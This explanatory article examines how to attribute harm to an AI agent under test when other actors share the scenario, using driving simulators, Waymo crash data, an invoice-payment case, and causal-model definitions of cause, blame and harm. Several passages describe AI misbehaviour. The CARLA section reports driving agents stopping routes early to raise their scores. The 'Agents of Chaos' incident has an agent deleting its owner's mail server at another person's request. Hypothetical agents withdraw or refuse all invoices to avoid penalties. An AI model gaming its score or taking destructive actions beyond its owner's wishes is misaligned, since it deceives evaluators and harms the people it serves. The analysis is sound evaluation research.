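# Attributing responsibility for harms in evaluations of AI agents among other actors

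## The scoring problem and two test cases

In the evaluation of AI agents, responsibility attribution means deciding how much of a bad outcome to count against one system when several actors helped cause it. An AI agent is software that takes actions to carry out a task, such as steering a car or rebooking a flight. To evaluate one, a tester puts it in a situation, lets it act, and scores the record of what happened. The system being scored is the agent under test. It often shares the situation with other actors, meaning any other people, vehicles or AI agents whose behaviour affects the outcome. In a driving simulator, the agent under test is the test car, and the other actors are the surrounding cars and pedestrians. In a customer-service test, a second language model usually plays the customer.

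The simplest score is a count of harms, such as collisions, failed tasks, or money lost. But this count describes the whole group of actors, so it can change a lot even when the agent under test stays the same.

Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, ran one agent through 375 customer-service tasks seven times, changing only the language model that played the customer. The agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796. One simulated customer accounts for half of that range; with the other six, the agent scored at least 0.720. Some of the customers' mistakes made the agent's work easier. Their most common mistake was volunteering details before the agent asked for them, which barely changed the score but shortened successful runs by about one step.

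Other benchmarks show less of this. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a manual check found that only 4 of 312 replies from the simulated user were wrong. Annotators for *τ-Knowledge* (2026) looked for user errors that could make a correct agent fail, and found them in 4 of 194 conversations. So a carefully built simulated user may distort the count very little. The distortion was larger with real people in *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), where agents succeeded in 61% of tasks, or 75% once the researchers set aside failures that came from the user or the test environment.

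In driving tests the distortion can be much larger. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 656 simulated drives under two kinds of traffic. In one, the surrounding cars repeated recorded movements whatever the test car did (log replay). In the other, they braked when something blocked their way. The number of drives with collisions that the paper's rule did not attribute to the test car was 195 under replay and 9 with reacting traffic. Drives with collisions attributed to the test car rose from 113 to 139, a change too small to distinguish from chance. A tester who looked only at the total would have concluded that the driving software had become much safer, although only the traffic had changed.

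The same problem arises on real roads. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* covers 45 serious crashes over six months involving Waymo's driverless taxis. In 24 of them the taxi was not moving, and in another 7 someone ran into it from behind. Throwing out all such crashes could hide differences in driving, because how a car drives seems to affect how often others hit it. *Rise of the machines*, a comparison with human drivers from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's driverless cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human drivers. That gap would be hard to explain if those crashes were purely the following driver's doing.

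### Five senses of responsibility

Some of the disagreement about whom to charge comes from the word itself. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, follow the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in separating causal, role, legal and moral responsibility. Lists of this kind vary: one that *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) reproduces adds the trustworthiness of a person or organisation. For scoring, it helps more to pull out fault, which Porter and colleagues treat as one of the conditions for legal and moral responsibility. That gives five senses:

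- An actor causes a harm if its conduct was one of the things that brought the harm about. It need not be the only cause or the main one.
- An actor is at fault if its conduct fell below the standard of care, the level of caution that someone in its position has to show.
- An actor is blameworthy if it fell short, could have done otherwise, and knew or could reasonably have foreseen what would follow.
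- An actor is legally liable if a court can punish it or make it pay.
- An actor has a role if some task or duty was already its own before anything went wrong, such as watching the road or checking a payment.

Fault and blame are the easiest pair to confuse. Fault depends on whether the actor met the standard of care, which is what a reasonable person doing the same job would have done. Blame also depends on what that particular actor could have known.

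The UK Supreme Court case *R v Hughes* (2013) shows that someone can be causally involved in a death without being at fault. Hughes was driving faultlessly when another driver, who had taken heroin and was badly overtired, veered across the road into his camper van and died. Prosecutors charged Hughes with causing the death while driving uninsured and without a full licence. The Court of Appeal ruled that he had legally caused it. The Supreme Court disagreed because he had contributed nothing except "his presence as a motorist capable of being hit". It reasoned that holding him responsible on that ground would confuse the offence of driving uninsured with the far more serious one of killing someone.

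With more actors, the different senses of responsibility are spread more widely among them. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) examines the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the road. The driving software contributed to the crash by issuing a late warning. The safety driver, whose role was to watch the road, was distracted and pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber's weak risk analysis was also a cause, but no court tested the company's liability. The pedestrian also contributed, by crossing illegally, but bore no liability.

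Porter and colleagues assume that an AI system cannot be morally or legally responsible because it is not a legal person and, in their view, cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. If they are right, no score can measure an AI agent's blame or liability in the full sense. A score can still record whether the agent caused a harm, did its task, and met a standard of conduct. A tester can also borrow the knowledge condition from blame and ask whether the agent had enough information to foresee the harm.

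### But-for causes, careless actors and non-reactive ones

The usual legal test for a cause is the but-for test. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains, a defendant's act is a but-for cause if the victim would not have suffered the same harm without it. The test is counterfactual because it concerns events that never took place. Unlike a court, a tester with a simulator can often change one act and run the scene again, but someone still has to decide what replaces the act. "Without the braking" could mean gentler braking or none, and the two may lead to different outcomes.

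The but-for test can count several people as causes of one harm, including someone who, like Hughes in his driving, did nothing wrong. It fails when two acts would each have been enough to cause the harm, since neither was necessary; formal definitions of cause try to fix this. The test also ignores differences in ability. In an example from *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), two drivers will crash if neither brakes. If both have the same chance of failing to brake, but only one could have ruled out the collision, the paper assigns more of the responsibility to that driver.

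Ability also separates a careless actor from a non-reactive one. A careless actor could have taken more care, while a non-reactive actor follows a course fixed in advance that the agent under test cannot alter. The two may look identical on a screen. For example, a recorded car might hit a test car without slowing. Its driver may have been fully attentive during the recording and kept going because the road ahead was clear. Nobody in that scene fell below a standard of care, and the car failed to react because of how the tester built the simulation.

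*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), an experiment with mock jurors, treats separately each party's causal contribution, its intention, whether it should have prevented the harm (given its role, a promise or a warning), and whether it could have done so with reasonable effort. A careless driver should have braked and could have done so, but there is no sensible answer to the question of what the replayed car could have done.

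The categories can overlap, because a tester may script an actor to imitate a careless person. The actor's behaviour is then fixed, but it represents carelessness that happens in the world, and the tester can ask how common that is.

### The braking case

A test car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when a plastic bag blows into its path. It brakes hard, at 6 m/s², and stops. A second car, 20 m behind and also doing 15 m/s, hits it.

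The test car takes 15 / 6 = 2.5 seconds to stop and covers 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 m in that time. The following car therefore has 20 + 18.75 = 38.75 m of road before the point where the test car's rear bumper stops. The outcome depends on who or what is driving the following car.

Suppose it is a driver who reacts after one second and then brakes equally hard. The car travels 15 m during the reaction and 18.75 m while braking, so it stops after 33.75 m with 5 m to spare. Each extra tenth of a second of delay adds 1.5 m, so a driver who brakes this hard avoids contact by reacting within about 1.3 seconds. A careless driver who looks up only after two seconds hits the stationary test car at roughly 11 m/s.

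Now suppose the follower is a replayed car that never brakes. It covers the 38.75 m in just under 2.6 seconds and strikes the test car, which has only just stopped, at the full 15 m/s.

If the test car had ignored the bag and held its speed, the gap would have stayed at 20 m in every version. Li and colleagues show the same contrast in one of their simulated drives, where a replayed vehicle runs into the slowing test car and a reacting one brakes. The bag case involves harder braking than most of the collisions they found. Of the replay collisions that their rule did not attribute to the test car, nearly all were rear-end collisions, but only 6% followed braking above 4 m/s². Ordinary slowing is enough to cause a collision when the vehicle behind cannot respond.

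### The invoice case

A company lets AI agents pay its suppliers. One agent reads an invoice and copies the account number wrongly into a payment request. The agent under test submits the payment without checking the number. The payment needs approval from a third actor, which the tester has scripted to approve everything. The company loses 10,000 euros.

Any one of the three could have prevented the loss by acting correctly, whether by copying the number accurately, checking it before paying, or refusing approval. Each failure is therefore a but-for cause. The approver, however, could have refused only if the tester had rewritten the script.

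The three act in sequence, each working on what the previous one handed over. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, say that agents' contributions are particularly hard to separate in such sequences because earlier decisions shape later ones. An agent's behavior may also depend on the other agents present. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns that an agent may show a property in one group and not in another. For example, an agent that skips the check when an approver comes after it might well perform the check when none does.

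The case is simpler than real incidents, since everyone can see what each actor did and what would have prevented the loss. In an incident from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an AI agent deleted its owner's entire mail server because somebody else asked it to. Those who might be responsible include the person who asked, the agent, the developers who gave it unrestricted access to the machine, and the company that trained the model.

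### What the score is for

A rule for charging harm can suit one purpose and fail at another, and scores of this kind have at least four uses.

A tester can compare systems using a rule that treats them alike, without judging fault correctly in every crash. Waymo publishes a comparison of its crash rate with that of human drivers, covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. If Waymo's cars and human drivers face the same traffic, other people's mistakes affect both crash rates. Even log replay may have only a limited effect on comparisons. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, four driving systems ranked in the same order whether the surrounding traffic was replayed or reacted to them, though the scores of adjacent systems were too close to separate.

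Training is more demanding, because the agent adapts to whatever the score rewards. If the rule never penalizes a test car for being hit from behind, the car can brake needlessly without losing points, but if the rule always penalizes it, the car may learn to keep going when it should stop. Triantafyllou and colleagues distinguish blame scores, which evaluate agents' contributions to a bad result, from the credit signals that help agents learn. They also propose a condition that matters for incentives, which is that an agent's blame should not increase when it switches to a policy that improves the joint result while the other agents' policies stay the same.

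The decision to release a system depends on whether it is acceptably safe in the setting where people will use it. Developers of safety-critical systems usually argue this in a safety case, a documented justification of how they have reduced the risks. Harm counts here even when no one is at fault, because people still get hurt. Ryan and colleagues accept that some risk will remain, and note that it may be unfair to hold a developer who exercised due diligence responsible for an accident. A regulator could therefore refuse to approve a system even if its developer did nothing wrong.

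Compensation needs someone who can pay. The UK Supreme Court observed in *R v Hughes* that the public expects anyone injured through another driver's fault to be properly compensated, and that for decades British motor insurers have jointly covered victims of uninsured drivers. The money for those victims comes from people who had no part in the crash. When an AI agent does the damage, a person or company has to pay, because the agent owns nothing. The company in the invoice case can recover its 10,000 euros only once, so the payers' shares must add up to the loss, a constraint that doesn't apply to a training signal.

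## Charging the agent for every harm it is part of

The simplest way to attribute harm is to ignore fault. Any harm that the agent under test is part of counts fully against it, whatever the other actors did.

Charging the agent for every harm it is part of spares the tester from judging who was at fault. A fault rule needs a standard of care, and the company whose agent is being tested has an incentive to dispute that standard. It is much harder to dispute that a collision happened or that 10,000 euros is missing. Waymo says it leaves fault out of its public crash figures because responsibility for a crash is a legal determination.

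The rule also gives an agent no credit for being technically blameless. Suppose a test car has a green light and can see another vehicle about to run the red. Under a fault rule, the car can drive on without penalty, because the other driver would be blamed for the collision. If every collision counts equally against the car, it scores better by waiting.

The test car protects the other driver from the consequences of a mistake by waiting, and a no-fault score gives it full credit. That credit can be large. Waymo simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its own software in place of one of the parties. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the party that had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other party. A score that counted only at-fault collisions would give no credit for that 82%, because it would have charged those crashes to someone else anyway.

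### Driving scores that penalize any collision

CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, has a public leaderboard that works this way. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, a car's score on a route is the percentage of the route it completes multiplied by a penalty factor:

P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ)

Here nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j, and cⱼ is the weight of that type. A collision with a pedestrian has a weight of 1.0, one with another vehicle 0.7, one with a fixed object 0.6, and running a red light 0.4. A car that finishes its route with one vehicle collision therefore scores 100 / 1.7 = 58.8. The criteria include no test of who caused the collision.

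*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) describes a failure in which the test car hits another vehicle while turning through dense traffic, and a pedestrian then walks into the stationary car. Read literally, the published weights penalize the contact with the pedestrian more than the collision with the vehicle. Somebody else's mistake can also lower the car's score twice because, as *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) points out, collisions often block the route or make the car exceed the time limit, which reduces the completion percentage too.

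### Crash rates and liability claims

Waymo applies the same rule when it compares its taxis with human drivers on real roads. In its latest figures, which run to June 2026, the taxis had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury. The reduction is smaller for less severe crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 68% fewer crashes per mile in four cities, counting only those that a person would typically report to the police (Safe Home Alabama, 2026).

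Waymo counts a crash as an injury crash if anybody, inside or outside the taxi, is reportedly hurt. It takes its own crashes from the reports that US regulators require of driverless operators, and human drivers' crashes from police records, adjusted upward because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. A crash counts even if someone drives into the back of a taxi that has stopped in the road. It does not count if the taxi was legally parked or made no contact, because police data also exclude such vehicles when the drivers are human. The measure therefore misses some harm, such as when a taxi swerves and causes two other cars to hit each other.

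If every vehicle in a crash is charged with the whole crash, a fleet's crash rate should be compared with the number of crashed vehicles per mile, not the number of crashes per mile. When two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has had one crash in 100. In the United States in 2022, there were 3.3 crashed vehicles and 1.9 crashes per million miles. A tester who compared a fleet's rate with the second figure would make the fleet look about 1.7 times as dangerous as it is.

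Liability insurance claims are a narrower measure, because third-party liability insurance pays other people for harm that the insured party is legally responsible for. A driver who runs into a stationary taxi would normally have little to claim from Waymo. The reinsurance company Swiss Re has worked with Waymo on two studies of such claims. The first covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers, and no bodily-injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the results of the second, which covered 25.3 million miles in four cities. Property-damage claims were 88% lower than for the overall driving population, and bodily-injury claims were 92% lower. The reductions were 86% and 90% against newer cars alone, which Waymo (2024) defines as 2018–2021 models with driver-assistance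 systems.

The 92% and the 82% cover different mileages and use different benchmarks, so the difference between them can't simply be attributed to other people's mistakes. Claims data also leave out harms for which nobody files a claim, and filing a claim does not establish fault.

The types of crash are more informative. In Waymo's figures to March 2026, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the human benchmark (13 against 340), while front-to-rear injury crashes were only 48% below it (73 against 139). Front-to-rear crashes make up about a sixth of the benchmark's injury crashes but nearly half of Waymo's. This is roughly what one would expect if the software has removed most of its own mistakes but can do less about the driver behind. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares only the mix of crash types. That comparison needs no mileage data, but it cannot replace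 the crash rate because it doesn't show how often crashes happen.

### Why a full charge produces care

Economists have a separate argument for charging the full loss, based on incentives. From the 1970s on, John Prather Brown, Steven Shavell, and William Landes with Richard Posner developed a model of accidents in which both sides can take care. Care costs something but makes an accident less likely. The best outcome minimizes the total of care costs and expected losses.

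Suppose an accident causes a loss of 100 and care costs each party 3. The chance of an accident is 10% if neither takes care, 6% if one does and 2% if both do. With no care the expected total cost is 10. With one careful party it is 3 + 6 = 9, and with two it is 6 + 2 = 8, so both should take care.

Whether the agent does so depends on its expected cost, which the table gives. This includes the cost of the care the agent itself takes.

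| What the agent pays | Other careful: agent careful / careless | Other careless: agent careful / careless |
|---|---|---|
| The full loss | 5 / 6 | 9 / 10 |
| Half the loss | 4 / 3 | 6 / 5 |
| The full loss, but only if careless | 3 / 6 | 3 / 10 |

An agent that pays the full loss takes care whatever the other party does, because care costs it 3 and lowers the expected loss by 4. An agent that always pays half would save only 2 by spending 3, so it doesn't take care. With these numbers, it would take care only if its share exceeded 75%. If both parties pay half, neither takes care and the total is 10, the worst possible result.

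A tester can charge two agents 100 each for the same accident, but courts cannot, because compensation has to add up to the loss. If the injurer fully compensates the victim, the victim has no financial reason to take care, and the total is 9.

The last row of the table is a simple fault rule, which also works and gives the careful agent more to lose by becoming careless. But someone has to set the standard correctly. If the standard requires no care, the agent is never charged and takes none. If it requires too much, the agent wastes effort. Say that a further precaution costs 1.5 and lowers the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%, which saves only 1. If the fault rule requires this precaution, the agent will take it, since its total cost is 4.5 with the precaution and an expected 5 without it. An agent charged for every accident will leave it out, since the precaution would raise its expected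 cost from 5 to 5.5. The full charge leads the agent to the right level of care without anyone setting a standard, provided the score weights the harm correctly.

A scripted actor, however, does not respond to charges. Assigning part of the loss to it reduces the agent's charge without making the scripted actor more careful. If the scripted actor is always careless, the agent's care still lowers the chance of an accident from 10% to 6%. That reduction is worth the 3 that care costs, but the agent will take care only if it bears more than 75% of the loss. If incentives are the only concern, the tester should therefore charge the agent for the whole loss.

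That conclusion holds only if careful behavior reduces harm in the test as it does in the world. When another car is replayed from a recording and never brakes, stopping for a pedestrian can make a collision more likely. Charging the agent in full for such collisions then teaches it not to stop for pedestrians.

### Noise, unequal traffic and withdrawal

Some harms would happen whatever the agent did, and counting them makes differences between agents harder to detect. Suppose one driving system crashes through its own mistakes in 2% of tests and another in 4%. If those are the only crashes, a gap of that size is statistically significant at the usual 5% level after roughly 560 tests of each system. If each system also has crashes that neither could have avoided in another 20% of tests, the gap is still two percentage points, but it takes about 3,400 tests of each to reach significance. Running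 both systems through the same scenarios removes much of this noise, because the unavoidable crashes then affect both alike.

Nobody can repeat the scenes on real roads, so the comparison is fair only if the traffic was similar. Waymo adjusts its human benchmark to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. Simulated people raise the same difficulty. Given the spread that Jain and Sandhu found for a single agent, two agents could swap ranks just because they met different simulated customers.

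The incentive to withdraw is a deeper problem, because an agent that does nothing is part of very few harms. In the economic model, when both sides take care on a trip, the agent's care and expected losses total 5. If the trip is worth 20 to the passenger but the score gives the agent only 4 for completing it, the agent does best by staying parked.

Zimmerlin and colleagues found this incentive in an earlier CARLA score. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, penalties multiplied, so each vehicle collision cut the score to 60% of what it had been. If a fraction I of the score survives each kilometre, a car that completes a fraction x of a route of L kilometres can expect a score of about

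100 · x · I^(Lx)

which peaks at x = 1 / (L ln(1/I)). The researchers estimated that their software kept 43% of its score per kilometre. On a route of 10.3 km it should therefore have stopped after about 1.2 km. They tried it, with a stop at around 1.5 km. The software completed 11% of its routes instead of 69%, and its average score rose from 0.96 to 5.10. None of the leading entries in the competition completed much more than 18%, from which Zimmerlin and colleagues infer that all of them stopped early in some form, deliberately or not.

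The current CARLA formula adds penalties up before applying them, so at a steady rate of infractions the score always rises with distance. For a poor driver the rise is small. A car that steadily collects ten points of penalty over a route scores 5 after a tenth of the route and 9 at the end. Stopping can still give a higher score when the danger is concentrated in one place. Suppose a car has driven 90% of its route cleanly and comes to a difficult junction. If it stops there, it scores 90, leaving aside penalties for slow driving. If it goes on, it scores 100 if it finishes cleanly and 58.8 if it hits a vehicle. Stopping therefore gives it the higher expected score once it puts the chance of a collision above 24%.

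### Charging by what each agent could have changed

Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, take a middle course. They study robots that cause harm only in combination, such as warehouse robots that block a narrow corridor for people when several carry large shelves through it. A central monitor calculates a penalty for the joint result, regardless of fault, and divides it among the robots according to how much each could have reduced it.

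To find that out, the method compares the actual situation with reachable alternatives that differ only in things the robot controls, such as the size of the shelf it carries. Let R be the joint penalty, Rᵢ the lowest penalty that robot i could have brought about, and R* the largest penalty possible. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, robot i gets the weight

bᵢ = ½ (R* + R − Rᵢ)

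and pays the fraction bᵢ / Σb of the joint penalty. The rule needs no standard of care, but it does need a model of what would have happened otherwise.

In simulations of underwater sampling, a kitchen and a warehouse, the method lowered joint penalties more than the alternatives the researchers tried, with only half of the robots changing their behaviour. Two real robots using the method spent 10% of the time in harmful states, compared with 40% when they ignored side effects and 39% under a simpler rule that penalised each robot for the difference it made.

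The formula charges even a robot that could have changed nothing, because R* enters every weight, although Rustagi and Saisubramanian describe the charge as proportional to a robot's ability to reduce the harm. In the invoice case, R and R* are both 10,000 euros. The agent that copied the number and the agent under test could each have brought the loss to zero, so each has a weight of 10,000. The scripted approver could have changed nothing, yet it has a weight of 5,000. The charges are 4,000, 4,000 and 2,000 euros, and the approver's charge has no deterrent effect.

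Dividing the penalty weakens incentives less here than in the economic model, because these robots never do their tasks less well to reduce side effects. They consider only the best ways of doing their tasks and choose the one with the lowest penalty, so even a small penalty is enough to influence their choice. An agent that weighs the penalty against the burden of taking care would need a larger one.

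### The invoice and braking cases

In the invoice case, charging the agent under test the full 10,000 euros works well for training, because checking the account number would have prevented the loss and the agent cannot shift part of the charge to an approver who was never going to refuse. The tester can also charge the full amount to the agent that miscopied the number.

A no-fault score fails to penalize an agent that skips a check if a competent approver catches the error and prevents the loss. It gives that agent the same full credit as one that catches others' errors. An agent that refuses every invoice also gets a perfect score unless unpaid suppliers count as a harm.

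In the braking case, whether the test car is charged depends on the driver behind it. An attentive driver avoids the collision, so there is no charge, even though the test car braked hard for a plastic bag. If the driver takes two seconds to react, the test car is charged in full. That charge is useful because the test car could have prevented the collision by braking more gently. At 3.9 m/s² instead of 6, it would have needed about 29 m to stop, and even the slower driver would have stopped just short of it.

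Whenever the test car stops on that stretch of road, the replayed car hits it, however gently it brakes. Suppose the test car is unsure whether the object ahead is a bag or a child. Under CARLA's published weights, stopping scores 58.8 because of the collision, while driving on scores 100 if the object is a bag and 50 if it is a child. To maximize its expected score, the test car should stop only if it is more than 82% sure that the object is a child.

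## What counts as a cause of harm: structural causal models

To assign responsibility to agents based on what they could have changed, a tester needs a model of what would have happened if they had acted differently. The usual tool is a structural causal model, which consists of variables and equations. Factors outside the model set the values of some variables, and the equations calculate the rest from the values of other variables. To find out what would have happened if one variable had been different, the tester fixes it at a chosen value and solves the other equations again.

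The invoice case takes five variables, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- E: the copying agent enters a wrong account number.
- K: the agent under test checks the number.
- P: the payment request carries a wrong number. P = 1 when E = 1 and K = 0.
- A: the approver approves the payment.
- L: the company loses the money. L = 1 when P = 1 and A = 1.

In the actual case, E = 1, K = 0 and A = 1, so P = 1 and L = 1. If the tester overrides K with 1, P and L both become 0, so the skipped check is a but-for cause of the loss. Overriding E or A with 0 also prevents the loss, so the copying mistake and the approval are but-for causes too.

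A competent approver would follow the equation "A = 1 only when P = 0". The scripted approver's equation is "A = 1", which contains no other variable, so nothing the agent under test does can affect A. A structural causal model represents a non-reactive actor this way. The tester can still override A, so the scripted approval counts as a cause like any other.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it, and later work on harm builds on this version. An act is an actual cause of an event if it meets three conditions:

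- AC1: The act and the event both happened.
- AC2: Changing the act would have prevented the event, if necessary while holding some other variables at the values they actually had.
- AC3: The cause contains nothing superfluous, meaning that no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

AC3 stops "dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing" from counting as the cause of a fire. AC2 is the main condition, and it is the same as the but-for test if the tester holds no other variables fixed.

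Variables are held fixed to deal with preemption, where one cause produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, but Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so her throw fails the but-for test.

Halpern's model has variables for Suzy's throw, Billy's throw, each rock hitting the bottle, and the bottle shattering. Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock doesn't hit. Suzy's throw is an actual cause because, if we remove it and hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit, the bottle doesn't shatter. Billy's throw is not an actual cause, because Suzy's rock shatters the bottle whether or not he throws, even if other variables are held at their actual values.

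The same thing can happen with AI agents. Suppose a backup agent pays any invoice still open at the end of the day, and would have used the same wrong account number. The company would then have lost its 10,000 euros even if the agent under test had never submitted the payment. Under the but-for test, the agent's payment is therefore not a cause of the loss, even though the backup never acted. The payment does count as a cause under the Halpern-Pearl definition, which allows the tester to hold the backup's inaction fixed.

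It is less clear what counts as a cause when two acts contribute to the same harm. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kg of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60 kg, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kg to kill the fish, each company is a but-for cause. If 50 kg is enough, neither company is a cause by itself under the 2015 definition, but the two acts together are, and each is "part of a cause". If it takes 80 kg, only A is a cause. The earlier definitions could also make B a cause at 80 kg, provided A could have dumped some intermediate amount, such as 50 kg. Halpern says that the right answer isn't clear, and that B would typically count as a contributor in law.

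### Degrees of responsibility and blame

An act either is an actual cause or is not. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this into a number between 0 and 1. If an act is a cause, its degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the act decisive. If it is not a cause, the degree is 0.

When a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote decided the result. With k as the number of switches needed, each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), or 1/6. When the vote is 6–5, every vote for the winner is decisive, so k = 0 and each of the six voters has a degree of 1. The five who voted for the loser have a degree of 0.

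These degrees are not shares of a total, because they add up to 11/6 in the 11–0 election and 6 in the closer one. In the invoice case, each of the three actors has a degree of 1, so a tester who multiplied each degree by the loss would assign a total of 30,000 euros for a loss of 10,000. Dividing the loss among the actors requires a different kind of rule, such as the Shapley value.

The degree of responsibility also falls as more agents misbehave. If two agents each leak the same password, and either leak would have been enough for a break-in, each has a degree of 1/2. With ten such agents, it is 1/10. A training penalty based on this degree would therefore be weaker in the situations where bad behaviour is most common.

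Chockler and Halpern's measure seems to match how people assign responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research in the social sciences, describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which participants judged members of a group playing a triangle-counting game. The measure predicted the participants' judgments better than either a simple counterfactual test or a rule based on how far each player's count was from the correct number. This is evidence about what people think, and a tester may have reasons to score differently.

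Chockler and Halpern define degree of responsibility for a known set of facts, and define degree of blame separately to account for what the agent believed before it acted. Degree of blame is the average degree of responsibility across the situations the agent thought possible, weighted by how likely it thought each one was.

Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

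In the invoice case, suppose the agent under test puts the chance of a wrong account number at 2% and expects the approver to catch nine errors out of ten. By these estimates, skipping the check leads to a loss with probability 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. The skipped check would be decisive whenever such a loss occurred, so the degree of blame is 0.002. If the agent knew the approver approves everything, the degree of blame would be 0.02.

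A tester can also measure blame by what the agent should have believed. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Given what the doctor believed, the degree of blame for the patient's death is zero. But the medical literature documents the danger, and a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known about it and taken the patient's blood pressure. On that basis, the degree of blame is high. For an AI agent, this measure is easier to apply than one based on actual beliefs, because a tester can see what information the agent had but may have no reliable way to find out what probabilities it assigned.

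### From causing to harming

An act can cause an outcome without harming anyone. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, therefore add two things to the causal model. One is a utility for each outcome, a number that measures how well off the person is. The other is a default utility, the level of well-being against which to judge the outcome. An act harms a person if it meets two conditions:

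- H1: The person ends up below the default utility.
- H2: There is an alternative act such that choosing the actual act rather than the alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

"Caused" here has the Halpern-Pearl meaning, so H2 allows the tester to hold other variables fixed. The act *strictly* harms the person if it also meets a further condition for that alternative:

- H3: The outcome that the alternative would really have produced, with nothing else held fixed, is no worse for the person than what happened.

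The default separates harming someone from failing to benefit them. In any country, not tipping leaves a waiter worse off than tipping would. In the United States, waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, so Beckers and colleagues take receiving a tip as the default, and withholding it is a harm. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, a waiter who gets none does not fall below the default, so H1 fails.

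The main example is an autonomous car on a highway that detects a stationary car ahead, which it would hit in 8 seconds. Its designers assumed that a driver needs 10 seconds to take control, so the system doesn't alert the driver, Bob. It steers into the safety fence, and the crash injures Bob, though much less severely than hitting the stationary car would have.

Let Bob's utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the stationary car. Suppose the system has only two options, steering into the fence or doing nothing, and that the default is for Bob to be unhurt.

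H1 holds because 0.5 is below 1. For H2, the alternative is doing nothing. The car did not actually hit the stationary car, so AC2 allows the tester to hold that fact fixed. If the system does nothing and there is still no collision, Bob is unhurt. Steering into the fence rather than doing nothing therefore caused a utility of 0.5 rather than 1, so the system harmed Bob.

H3 depends on what would actually have happened if the system had done nothing. The car would have hit the stationary car, leaving Bob with a utility of 0, which is worse than 0.5. H3 fails, so the system harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. The manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified because the alternative was worse.

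Bob replies that the system could have alerted him, and that he would then have swerved into the oncoming lane and back without getting hurt. This adds a third option to the model. If Bob is right about his driving, an alert would have led to a utility of 1, with no need to hold anything fixed, so H3 holds for that alternative and the system strictly harmed him. If he would instead have taken 10 seconds to react, an alert would have ended in the worse collision, and the manufacturer's verdict still holds.

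Beckers and colleagues locate the disagreement in what the system could have done and how Bob would have responded, but they don't say who is right. Under their definition, an act strictly harms someone if even one alternative meets the conditions, so adding options can create a verdict of strict harm but never remove one. Because a developer whose product is being tested therefore benefits from a short list of options, the tester should draw up the list. In this example, the manufacturer had built the system so that alerting Bob was not an option.

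*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) measures harm as how far the actual utility falls below the default utility or the utility of the better outcome, whichever is lower. If several alternatives qualify, the largest gap counts. In Bob's case, the harm is 0.5. Adding up harms to different people is more contentious. If a policy harms 1,000 people out of 100,000, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern think it matters whether those people are a random selection or all belong to one disadvantaged group.

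### Default outcomes and default actions

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a default action instead of a default level of well-being. They ask how much better off the person would have been if the agent had taken the default action. In symbols, the harm done by action a, compared with default action ā, is

h = E[ max(0, U(ā) − U(a)) ]

where U is the person's utility under each action and E is the average over what might have happened under the default, given what did happen. The maximum keeps cases where the default would have been worse from cancelling out the harm.

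Both groups of researchers discuss two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Patients harmed, compared with no treatment | 0% | 10% |
| Patients harmed, compared with all other options | 16% | 20% |

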